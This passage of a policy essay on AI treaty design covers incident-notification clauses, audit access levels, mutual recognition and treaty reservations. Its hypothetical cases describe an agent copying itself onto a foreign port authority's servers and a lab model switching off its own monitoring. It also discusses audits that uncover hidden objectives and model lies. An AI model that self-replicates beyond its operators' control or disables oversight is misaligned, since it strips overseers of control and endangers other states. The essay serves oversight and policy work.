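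Most of these items have an AI equivalent. Instead of the weather, recipients need to know which systems an agent can reach next and which credentials it holds. Instead of the release's physical form, they need the signs that identify the agent on their own networks. "Exact location" becomes at least three places: where the developer is, where the model is running and where the victims are. The most urgent item, whether anyone can still switch the system off, has no close nuclear counterpart.

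Financial regulation has a common reporting form that allows for national differences. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), which firms can use to report operational failures, including cyberattacks, to regulators. Some fields are compulsory and others optional, and the form requires more information as an incident moves from the first report to the last. Regulators can leave out optional fields, but any they use have the same meaning everywhere. The OECD's AI framework takes a similar approach. Both are non-binding, so they show that such a form can be designed but provide little evidence about whether governments would fill it in honestly.

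A short form that requires the word "unknown" in place of a blank is more informative than a long compulsory one. A long form could let analysts compare causes across countries, but a small ministry in an emergency will leave most of it blank, and a blank can mean "no", "unknown" or "we would rather not say". The first notice and the definitions of all fields should therefore be identical for all parties, while each party decides which optional fields to use.

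### The contact point

Under the nuclear convention, each party names a point of contact that is "available continuously", and the Agency keeps the list up to date. The health rules have a similar office, the national focal point. These contact points are worth copying because OpenAI's warning to Australia was delayed five days in a general government mailbox.

Knowing whom to contact does not guarantee a reply. Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' Defense Telephone Link, a separate military line, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China did not use it during the 2022 crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

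Treaty wording cannot guarantee that a government will answer a call. But regular test messages would reveal a failure to respond before an emergency, and would give the people at each end some practice with one another. Those people also need to understand AI. Chatham House considers channels between technical experts and policymakers essential, and Karson and Koh noted that the existing hotlines lack anyone who could judge how serious an AI incident is.

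The uniform core should require each party to run an office that answers at all hours, acknowledges messages and can reach a technical expert. The office can sit in different ministries in different countries. A country with no AI institute could use its national cybersecurity centre.

### Onward sharing and confidentiality

A state can send its notice to the countries it believes are affected, to all parties, or to the public. The nuclear convention combines the first two. The notifying state tells the affected states and the Agency, and the Agency must "forthwith" inform all parties, its own member states and any other state that may be affected. The Agency supplies the detailed information only to those that ask. Recipients may use the information without restriction, unless the sender provided it in confidence.

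The case for sharing incident notifications widely is stronger in AI than in nuclear safety, because nobody can forecast where an agent will go next, and a flaw in a popular model exists wherever people use that model. But people can also use a description of the flaw to exploit it. Companies will add that sharing exposes trade secrets, and intelligence agencies will worry about revealing how they found out about an incident.

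The nuclear convention's two stages suggest a solution. The first notice would contain nothing sensitive and go to every party at once. Europe could probably send it under the AI Act's exception for warnings. The details would follow under a confidentiality mark that means the same thing to every party, that recipients may use the information only to protect systems.

If one party leaks notices, the others are likely to share less in later ones. Governments are also likely to mark everything confidential if they can do so without giving a reason. A forum essay, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, argues that secrecy should rest on a specific identified risk and face review later. A treaty could achieve this with confidentiality marks that lapse after a set time. The essay also recommends using a technical channel between governments before anyone publicly blames a foreign party.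 The treaty can leave it to national law whether a government later publishes an incident at home.

### Protecting those who report

Reporting carries risks for the state, the company and the employee involved. Other states may block the reporting state's AI services, just as India's yellow fever reservation puts travel at risk for countries that report the disease. The company may face lawsuits, and the employee may lose their job. Gomez and colleagues add that developers usually see danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

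Aviation investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. Full immunity for anyone who reports an incident would go further and would probably bring in more reports of near misses. But it would also let a company escape the consequences of its own negligence by reporting it, leaving victims worse off. A compromise is to bar the use of the notice as evidence of fault while leaving courts free to establish the same facts in other ways.

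If protection for those who report were weak, governments would receive few reports of near misses and would first hear of serious incidents from journalists or victims. The treaty should state, in identical words for every country, that a notice is not an admission of responsibility and that nobody may punish a person for reporting in good faith. Remedies for dismissed employees can differ between countries because labour law does.

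### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The United States and China have discussed something much lighter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, described two possible kinds of notice. The first would warn of a rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. The second would alert the other government to an action by an autonomous system that could be mistaken for an attack.

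The September summit produced less, since the leaders agreed on a channel without a duty to use it. Trump said the same week that the United States would not share its AI advances with China and that AI had taken up little of the talks, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent was still describing rapid warnings as a plan.

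Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published the most detailed proposal before that summit, and called it provisional. Their channel would be bilateral, civilian and voluntary. The two governments would use it only to share technical facts, not to assign blame or exchange intelligence. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. The State Department could run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator.

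They think this is more feasible than it looks because both governments have begun to fear the same things. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If both sides expect to benefit, neither can easily demand concessions for taking part. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, is more cautious. He told The Straits Times that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust.

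There is also disagreement about whether domestic reporting rules should come before an international channel. Paul Triolo wanted the domestic rules first. Karson and Koh accept that poor visibility into domestic incidents could cause confusion, but would start on the channel anyway because it will take time to build. The two positions are compatible if the first version of the channel carries only what governments already know.

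When reporting is voluntary, a government can infer nothing from the other side's silence. Under the proposal's narrower definition, an agent that quietly enters a foreign network might also go unreported, because it may not require a large-scale response until it is too late for one. The proposal would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere, which is sensible as long as doubtful cases stay in the channel. The two governments could still use the same form and definitions as a wider treaty without accepting its duty to report, which would make it much easier to join later.

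### A model clause

A notification article that follows these choices could be quite short.

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. A party shall notify the secretariat, and any state it believes to be affected, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system whose developer or operator is under its jurisdiction (a) has entered computer systems in another state without permission; (b) is running, or may be running, beyond the confirmed control of its developer or operator; (c) has given expert-level help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or (d) has caused, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or serious disruption of essential services in another state. The same duty applies to the theft of a frontier model's weights. | Only (d) depends on harm, and even there likely harm is enough. Engineers can observe the other events. |
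| 2. Intent is irrelevant. Events with the same cause within 90 days count as one event. | Officials seldom know intent in time. A single period is simpler than three. |
| 3. Each party shall require developers and operators to inform it within 24 hours of having such grounds, and shall send its first notice within 24 hours of having them itself. | Two clocks, neither of which waits for a full assessment. |
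| 4. The first notice shall give the times of the event and of its discovery, the system, the places affected, whether the system is still running, and what recipients can do. A party shall write "unknown" where necessary and send updates at least every three days until the event is over. | The nuclear convention's two stages, with a fixed interval. |
| 5. Each party shall maintain a contact point that answers at all hours and can reach a technical expert. The secretariat shall test it every month. | Unanswered tests reveal a dead line early. |
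| 6. The secretariat shall send every first notice to all parties at once. A party may mark later information confidential for a stated reason, for up to 90 days at a time. | Warnings travel freely, and secrecy needs a reason. |
| 7. A notice is not an admission of responsibility. No party shall punish, or allow others to punish, a person for reporting in good faith. | National law supplies the remedies. |
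| 8. A party may use the same form to report any other event. No party may make a reservation to this article. | Room for near misses and ongoing harms, with a fixed minimum. |

Suppose a shipping company in State X runs an agent built on a frontier model. At 06:00 on Monday its engineers discover that the agent has copied itself onto a port authority's servers in State Y. The cranes still work and nobody is hurt. Paragraph 1(a) clearly applies, and so does 1(b) unless the company can confirm that it can stop the copy. The company has until 06:00 on Tuesday to tell State X. If it does so at 15:00 on Monday, State X must send its notice by 15:00 on Tuesday. Under the AI Act's definition, the company would have nothing to report yet because no harm has occurred. Under the clause, State Y receives the notice and can disconnect the servers, and a third state that receives the same notice can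 check its own ports.

In the borderline case, a developer in State Z is testing an unreleased model in a laboratory when the model turns off its own monitoring. Engineers restore the monitoring forty minutes later, but it has no record of what the model did in between. There is no sign of a break-in or of harm abroad, so whether State Z must give notice depends on whether the model "may be running" beyond "confirmed control". If separate network records, which the model could not have altered, show that nothing left the building, the developer can confirm its control and State Z does not have to give notice. It might still do so voluntarily, because other developers' models could also turn off their monitoring.

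Without such records, the better reading is that State Z must notify, and can close the matter in an update if a search finds no copies. The company would probably reply that missing records are not grounds for believing anything, and "reasonable grounds" leaves some room for that argument. Two governments could well decide the point differently. A drafter could settle it in the technical annex by providing that missing records count as reasonable grounds whenever a model has disabled its own monitoring, though the parties would then receive some warnings about models that never left the laboratory.

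## Drafting the uniform core for audit access

Whether State Z had to warn anyone depended on network records that only its developer had seen. Under an audit clause, an outside evaluator would have had the right to read those records and could have told the other parties whether the model had stayed in the laboratory.

"Audit" needs a definition as much as "serious" did, because people use the word for anything from a week of questioning a chatbot to a year of work inside a company's data centres. If a treaty required an "independent audit" without defining the term, each party would decide for itself how extensive the audit had to be.

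### What an auditor can be given

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: sending prompts and reading the answers | Dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting brings out, and obvious failures of the safeguards | Whether a refusal reflects inability or a filter; any model the company has not offered |
| Queries with safeguards off | Roughly what the model could do if its safeguards failed or somebody removed them | Abilities that appear only under conditions nobody tried |
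| Internal documents: test results, risk assessments, incident records | Whether the company followed its own policy on paper, and whether it published only its best results | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the company withheld |
| Staff interviews | How people made decisions in practice | What staff do not know or are afraid to tell |
| Model internals: the weights, and the values the model computes on the way to an answer | Hidden objectives or knowledge that the answers do not reveal | The company's other models |
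| Sites and computing records | Undeclared training runs, and how well the company guards its weights | Work on hardware that the company never declared |

Evaluators call access limited to queries "black-box", access to some of a model's internals "grey-box" and access to all of them "white-box". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed what each adds in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With grey-box access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, evaluators can estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer without sampling thousands of answers. If they are also allowed to train the model a little further, they can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed. Evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

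Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the benefit of deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far into a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different one. When the task was to spot lies told by four large language models, a view of one internal layer was crucial and further layers mattered much less.

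The first two tasks used small models the researchers had built themselves, so their exchange rates don't belong in a treaty. The general finding is still useful to negotiators. A company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries and computing time instead, and for some audits that would be a fair trade, though not if the auditor worries that the company is doctoring the evidence. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which a team given the weights and training data found an objective that the organisers had hidden in a model, while a team with only query access did not.

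No level of access lets an auditor certify that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to a prompt can change a test score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. It cites the researcher Righetti's view that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A failure supports that conclusion only if the auditor tried hard enough to draw the ability out, so a failure after a week of queries with the filters on is weak evidence of safety.

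### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) combines these kinds of access into four levels. At the first, an evaluator spends a few weeks with query access and a handful of documents, mostly trusts the company's statements, and draws conclusions about one system. The second takes months and adds records, interviews and a partial view of the internals. It can catch carelessness and selective reporting but probably not determined fraud. The third provides several years of oversight with full access and should catch most concealment. The fourth assumes that the company is trying to deceive its auditors, and relies on unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records of what the hardware has done. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" because arms-control agreements need that degree of confidence.

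By the paper's own very uncertain estimates, the first level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million a year. Its assessment in January 2026 was that the top two were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but their timetable is still a reason for caution. A treaty negotiated now that demanded the fourth level would require something nobody can yet do. The second level is a realistic minimum, provided the parties can raise it later.

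### Who can look inside a model today

The EU's AI Office probably has the widest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page), the Office can evaluate a model itself if those documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the member states' AI Board, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

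The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to extend to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

Under Article 75a, the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 92 contains no such power for the underlying models, so the Office may be able to read a model's weights but not question the engineer who trained it. Its evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

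The Office used the lighter power first, sending formal requests for information in late August. Some covered developers' safety, security and independent external evaluations. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

The EU Code of Practice also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it can show that its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Adequate access can include the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards, but the Code asks only for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues think could mean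 anything from black-box to white-box. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Government institutes outside the EU mostly depend on agreements with developers for access to models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of these agreements, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of results. Developers also largely choose which governments get access. For example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández.

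The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was narrower still. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. No other outsiders investigated the event.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a common method. UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that its members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in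 December 2025.

The members run tests together to find out where their methods diverge. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and the EU's AI Office helped run its cybersecurity strand. The UK AI Security Institute's list of participants in that exercise does not include the United States. The Network can refine the shared tests a treaty will need, but it cannot make companies submit to them.

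### One model under two definitions

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 computing operations and sells it in two countries. Both have joined a treaty that requires "independent audits of frontier models" but leaves the details to each country. State P counts any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model, as the EU does for systemic risk, and defines an audit as one week of query access to the product on sale. State Q sets the threshold at 10^26, as California does, but requires four weeks of testing with safeguards off, plus access to internal records.

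The product's filters block 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with making a nerve agent. Without them, the model would give useful help almost every time. State P's auditor sends 500 such requests. The chance that the filters stop all of them, leaving the model with a clean record, is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Four weeks of testing at the same rate, or 2,000 requests, would still leave a 14% chance of a clean record (0.999^2000). A criminal who automates 10,000 requests can expect about ten answers.

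State Q's auditors would have found the problem on the first afternoon of testing the model without its filters, but they never test it because it is at half their audit threshold. Both governments have complied with the treaty, yet neither knows what the model can do.

A uniform test would help only with a uniform threshold, and vice versa. Agreeing on the threshold will be hard, since the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The figure belongs in a technical annex because it will need updating as better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires.

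The treaty should also require audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve the flagship product and miss a riskier research model with wider permissions. State P's definition covers only the product on sale, so its auditors would miss such a model.

Audits would be due before a model's first use outside the team that built it, after any major change to it, and after any incident notice about it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change during a 20-day evaluation, so the evaluators end up testing a slightly different version from the one the company releases. Auditors at the second assurance level can check for this by comparing statistical signatures of the two versions, and the treaty could require that check before a result counts.

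### When one party must accept another's audit

Under mutual recognition, a party accepts another party's audit as meeting its own requirement. The main argument for it is that separate audits would create larger problems. If each of twenty parties ran its own audit at the first level, auditing one model would cost $6 million to $12 million in total, based on Brundage and colleagues' figures. A frontier developer could easily pay that. The bigger problems are that twenty teams would compete for the same few experts and the same engineers' time, and that each team would be another way for secrets to leak.

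The example shows how recognition fails when access levels differ. If Q must accept P's certificate, Q's officials will treat the model as audited even though nobody has tested it without its filters. Other developers will take their models to P. Q could then keep its strict audits for the few companies that choose them, or lower its standard to P's. Q's stricter standard would not help P either, because Q's auditors never examined this model.

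Under a 1981 rule, OECD members accept each other's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory followed common test guidelines and common standards of good practice. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. An AI treaty could divide responsibility the same way. A party would have to accept another's audit findings if the auditor had at least the access that the treaty requires, the model is the same, and nothing material has changed since the audit. It could still restrict the model. If the report lacked a test, the party could ask for that test alone instead of a whole new audit.

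Recognition also depends on trusting the auditor. Drafters could start from EU rules, which require the Commission, when it appoints an expert, to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably realistic, since few people have evaluated frontier models without ever working with a developer. Qualifications are less settled. In June 2026 the AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on what external evaluators under the Code should have to show, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

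Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. A single international accreditor would be most uniform, but governments would have to agree on who runs it. National accreditors applying the same criteria could start sooner, but they would need to inspect one another's work. Otherwise, developers would choose auditors approved by the most lenient accreditor, just as they would choose the most lenient auditor if there were no accreditation.

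The published result should use the same headings everywhere, an approach the Paris Call already supports for evaluations. It should list the model's version, the dates, the access given, the access refused, the findings, and the conditions under which the findings stop being valid. A developer may have good reasons to remove details, such as a working method for defeating its filters. But the auditor should decide what to remove after hearing from the developer, and the list of refusals must stay in. Readers of the State P report would then have seen "safeguards off: not provided" next to the passing result.

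### The inspections nobody has asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, looks like a good model for a uniform clause on audit access. Article XXII bars reservations to the treaty's articles. Under Article IX, any party can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, to inspect any site on another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse this "challenge inspection", and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours.

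The drafters protected secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see at a site. The inspected state gets at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It then negotiates the site's boundary and the extent of access with them, and they must be inside within 108 hours of arriving. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of relevant substances. It may also limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

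Congress then gave the President a power that the treaty does not contain. Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019), the President may deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after deciding that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The preceding section makes it unlawful for any person to wilfully refuse an inspection. A President who denies one under the exception acts lawfully under U.S. law but probably puts the country in breach of the treaty. The same legislation forbids the OPCW to send samples out of the United States for analysis.

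Supporters of the convention objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and they feared that other nations would adopt similar provisions (Congressional Research Service, 2002). They had hoped to change the text when the House and Senate reconciled their versions, but Congress put the bill unamended into a large spending law in 1998.

Because the exemption is in a domestic statute, no depositary circulated it as a reservation, and other governments had no formal period in which to object. No government has tested it either, since no party is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a law journal article, discusses a question that the arms-control expert Paul Walker had asked about the American-led strikes of April 2018. He asked why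 the United States had not requested an OPCW inspection of Syria's chemical sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them.

A request for an inspection is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, so it would be unfair to blame the American exemption for the disuse of these requests. The convention's routine inspections of declared sites, which involve no accusation, have gone on for decades in the United States and elsewhere. AI negotiators should probably rely on audits that fall due automatically and keep inspections based on suspicion as a backup. They should also ask to see each party's implementing law before the treaty binds it, because a ban on reservations does not prevent a parliament from writing an exemption into that law.

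The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the same concern more openly. Its Additional Protocols give it wider access to a country's nuclear activities, usually at 24 hours' notice. The American protocol, in force since 2009, excludes access to activities of direct national security significance and to the places and information connected with them. The Agency accepted this exclusion as part of the agreement, which is public. States without nuclear weapons get no such exclusion under the standard text. They can ask for managed access, but it must not stop the Agency from checking for undeclared nuclear material.

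That exclusion does limited harm because the Agency is not trying to establish that the United States has no nuclear weapons. A similar exclusion would do more harm in an AI treaty, because the countries most likely to demand one have frontier developers, whose models are the reason for the audits.

### Secrets and weights

A company can object that any auditor could leak its secrets, and that uniform access forces it to take that risk with people chosen under a foreign government's rules. The danger is real. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have already lost research secrets to theft. According to Charnock and colleagues, researchers have reconstructed parts of a model's architecture using only the word probabilities it returned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

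Managed access addresses much of this, because an auditor can examine weights without taking them away. Evaluators can work on the company's premises, on its machines, or through an interface that runs their analysis and returns only the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats secure evaluation beyond query access as a problem that needs its own framework. A stronger technical method uses secure enclaves, sealed parts of a chip where a computation runs without either side seeing the other's data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Until it works at full scale, auditors will have to rely on supervised rooms and confidentiality agreements. Companies already use these in acquisitions to let a walled-off team see the other side's secrets.

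A party could also insist on auditors from the host country. This would avoid conflict with export-control laws, which can forbid a company to show certain information to foreign nationals. But a Chinese auditor's approval of a Chinese model would not reassure Washington, nor would an American auditor's approval of an American model reassure Beijing. Mixed teams are a better compromise, with host-country staff handling the weights while foreign experts choose the tests and watch them run. Foreigners would still learn something about the model, and some governments may refuse even that.

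A third method is to seal the result. The auditor would publish the short summary and deposit the full report, encrypted, with the treaty's secretariat, which would open it only if an incident notice later concerned that model. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the report on the day of deposit would reveal any later changes to it. Sealing protects secrets well and helps investigators after an accident, but it doesn't help a government prevent one, so the summary must still report any dangerous ability the auditor found.

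The remaining objection applies mostly to the deepest access. Auditors can test a model with its safeguards off, read records and interview staff without holding the weights, and these methods alone would have exposed the model in the example. The core can therefore require every party to allow them, along with enough access to the model's internals to check that the evidence is genuine.

| Clause | Identical for every party | Left to each party |
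|---|---|---|
| What | Every model above the annex's threshold, including models for internal use | Audits of smaller models |
| When | Before first use outside the development team, after major changes and after a notified incident, with at least 20 business days | Extra audits |
| Access | Safeguards off, test records, interviews, and enough of the internals to detect doctored evidence | Full access to weights and sites |
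| Who | Criteria for independence and skill, and disclosure of past contracts | Which national body accredits |
| Secrets | The methods of managed access on offer | Security clearances |
| Result | A standard summary that lists every refusal | Whether to publish more |
| Acceptance | Findings count in every party if the access and the model match | Whether to restrict the model |

The rule on refusing access needs the most careful wording. It could read: "A party may determine how an auditor examines a protected item. It may withhold the item only if it offers another means of establishing the same fact, and the published result shall record what the party withheld. No party may rely on its internal law to refuse an audit." Brundage and colleagues would add a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without justification, auditors draw the conclusion least favourable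 to it.

Suppose State P's defence ministry uses a version of the same model, trained further on classified data, and refuses auditors access to it. Under this wording, P can withhold the classified version if it opens the commercial one, with safeguards off, and lets auditors confirm that both came from the same base model. That would give other parties most of what they need to know about the nerve agent risk. To show what the extra training added, P would have to offer something else, perhaps a test in which foreign experts choose the questions and P's own cleared staff run it. If P offers nothing more, the published result will record this, and no other party has to accept that result as an audit of the classified version.

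## Choosing which departures to allow

A departure is any reservation, declaration, option or exemption that makes one party's duties differ from the others'. For example, the treaty itself lets State P withhold its classified model if it proves the same facts some other way. Negotiators will ask for many more departures. Drafters have to decide how to respond before anyone joins, because a party that has a right to depart is unlikely to vote to give it up later. Governments have tried at least six designs for handling departures.

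### Silence or a complete ban

The Genocide Convention of 1948 has no clause on reservations. Several states attached some anyway, and in 1951 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, advised that a reserving state could still be a party if its reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Vienna Convention later adopted that test. Many of the reservations excluded Article IX, which lets one party take another to the Court. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries over the 1999 bombing, the Court struck out the cases against the United States and Spain within weeks because both had reserved against that article. Both countries were still bound not to commit genocide, but the Court could not rule on whether they had complied. If an AI treaty had no clause on reservations, states would probably opt out of its audit clause in the same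 way while keeping the duty to cooperate.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, takes the opposite approach: Article 120 allows no reservations. By the start of 2025, 125 states had joined on those terms, so a ban need not keep membership small. But China, India, Russia and the United States stayed out, and the United States later signed agreements in which about a hundred governments promised not to hand Americans over to the Court. Those agreements achieved much of what a reservation would have done. Uruguay joined with a declaration that it would apply the Statute in accordance with its constitution, and Germany, Finland and other European states objected that the declaration was in effect a reservation.

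Nobody can know whether the United States would have joined under a softer clause. A reservation broad enough to satisfy the US government would probably have exempted American soldiers altogether, and the other parties might have gained little from American membership on those terms.

### Lists and menus

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in 2001, lets states make reservations to nine listed provisions and no others (Article 42). The permitted reservations are narrow. For example, a party must make it a crime to damage computer data, but may limit the offence to damage that causes serious harm. A federal state may limit its duties on domestic criminal law, but only if it can still cooperate with other countries. The duty to run a contact point that answers at all hours is not on the list, so it applies to every party. Parties must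 withdraw their reservations as soon as circumstances permit, and the Council's Secretary General may periodically ask them when they expect to do so.

About 80 states have joined, including the United States, which used the federal reservation. Russia stayed out, mainly because of a clause on access to data stored abroad, from which the list allows no departure, and later promoted a rival UN treaty. The list let every party know in advance how far the others could depart, but it did not prevent Russia from refusing the fixed part.

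If an agreement lists provisions that a state may exclude when it joins, a draft guideline in the International Law Commission's *Reservations to Treaties* (2000) would class a statement excluding one of them as a reservation. Under the Vienna rules, a reservation that a treaty expressly authorises does not need the other parties' acceptance, so their only chance to oppose a listed departure is while they are negotiating the list. An article that bars reservations would also need an exception for the listed departures.

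The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its Aircraft Protocol do not allow reservations, but they let states choose between rules on some points by declaration. The treaties let banks and leasing companies register a claim on an aircraft that courts in every party will recognise. The most valuable choice concerns bankrupt airlines. Under Alternative A, the administrator must hand the aircraft to the creditor after a fixed waiting period unless the airline has made good its defaults. Alternative B leaves more to the courts. A state may also choose neither and keep its own insolvency law.

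Creditors prefer Alternative A, and export-credit rules reward states that choose it. Export-credit agencies, the government bodies that guarantee loans to foreign buyers of their country's goods, follow common rules negotiated at the OECD. Under these rules, if a state makes the recommended declarations, including Alternative A with a waiting period of no more than 60 days, its airlines can get up to 10% off the minimum premium for a guarantee. Airlines therefore have a reason to press their governments to make the declarations.

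The state must also put its choices into national law to qualify, and India's experience shows why. India had declared for Alternative A with a two-month waiting period. When the airline Go First entered insolvency in May 2023, a tribunal's moratorium stopped lessors from recovering their aircraft. The government exempted aircraft from such moratoriums that October, but the lessors had to wait until April 2024 for a court to order the regulator to release the planes.

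An AI treaty could offer a similar reward for full audit access. If only parties that accepted it benefited from mutual recognition, companies would lobby for the stricter option. This method is a poor fit for incident notification, because the obvious reward is access to other parties' warnings, which no party should withhold.

### Departures that expire

The Rome Statute bans reservations but includes one exemption. Under Article 124, a state could declare on joining that for seven years it did not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France and Colombia used the clause. France gave up its exemption early, in 2008, and Colombia's expired in 2009, after which both had the same duties as the other parties without further negotiation. The parties agreed in 2015 to delete the article, but the deletion needs ratification by seven-eighths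 of them, so Ukraine was still able to invoke it when it joined in 2024. Because a time limit on each state's exemption does not stop new parties from claiming one, drafters who want the clause to close should set a final date for claims in the original text, which avoids the need for a later amendment.

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, which took effect in 2017, has the most complete version of this design. It bans reservations and sets deadlines for parties to stop making and trading in listed products that contain mercury, such as certain batteries and lamps. When a party joins, it can register an exemption from a deadline by stating in writing why it needs one, and the secretariat publishes the register. The exemption ends five years after the deadline unless the party names a shorter period. The conference of the parties can extend it once, for up to five more years, after considering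 a report on why the party still needs it and what the party is doing to end that need. An exemption from a 2020 deadline must therefore end by 2030.

The mercury example applies best to gaps in capacity. A country without trained evaluators needs time to train them, just as countries that lacked substitutes for a product needed time to find them. The example applies less well to objections of principle, because a government that will not show foreigners its military models is unlikely to change its mind after five years.

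### A framework treaty with protocols

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set no targets for reducing the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a separate treaty signed two years later, added them. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, noted that the Protocol took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but that they accounted for 82% of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals responsible. Every UN member later joined. The Protocol let developing countries with low consumption start the cuts ten years late, and richer parties paid for a fund to help them make the change.

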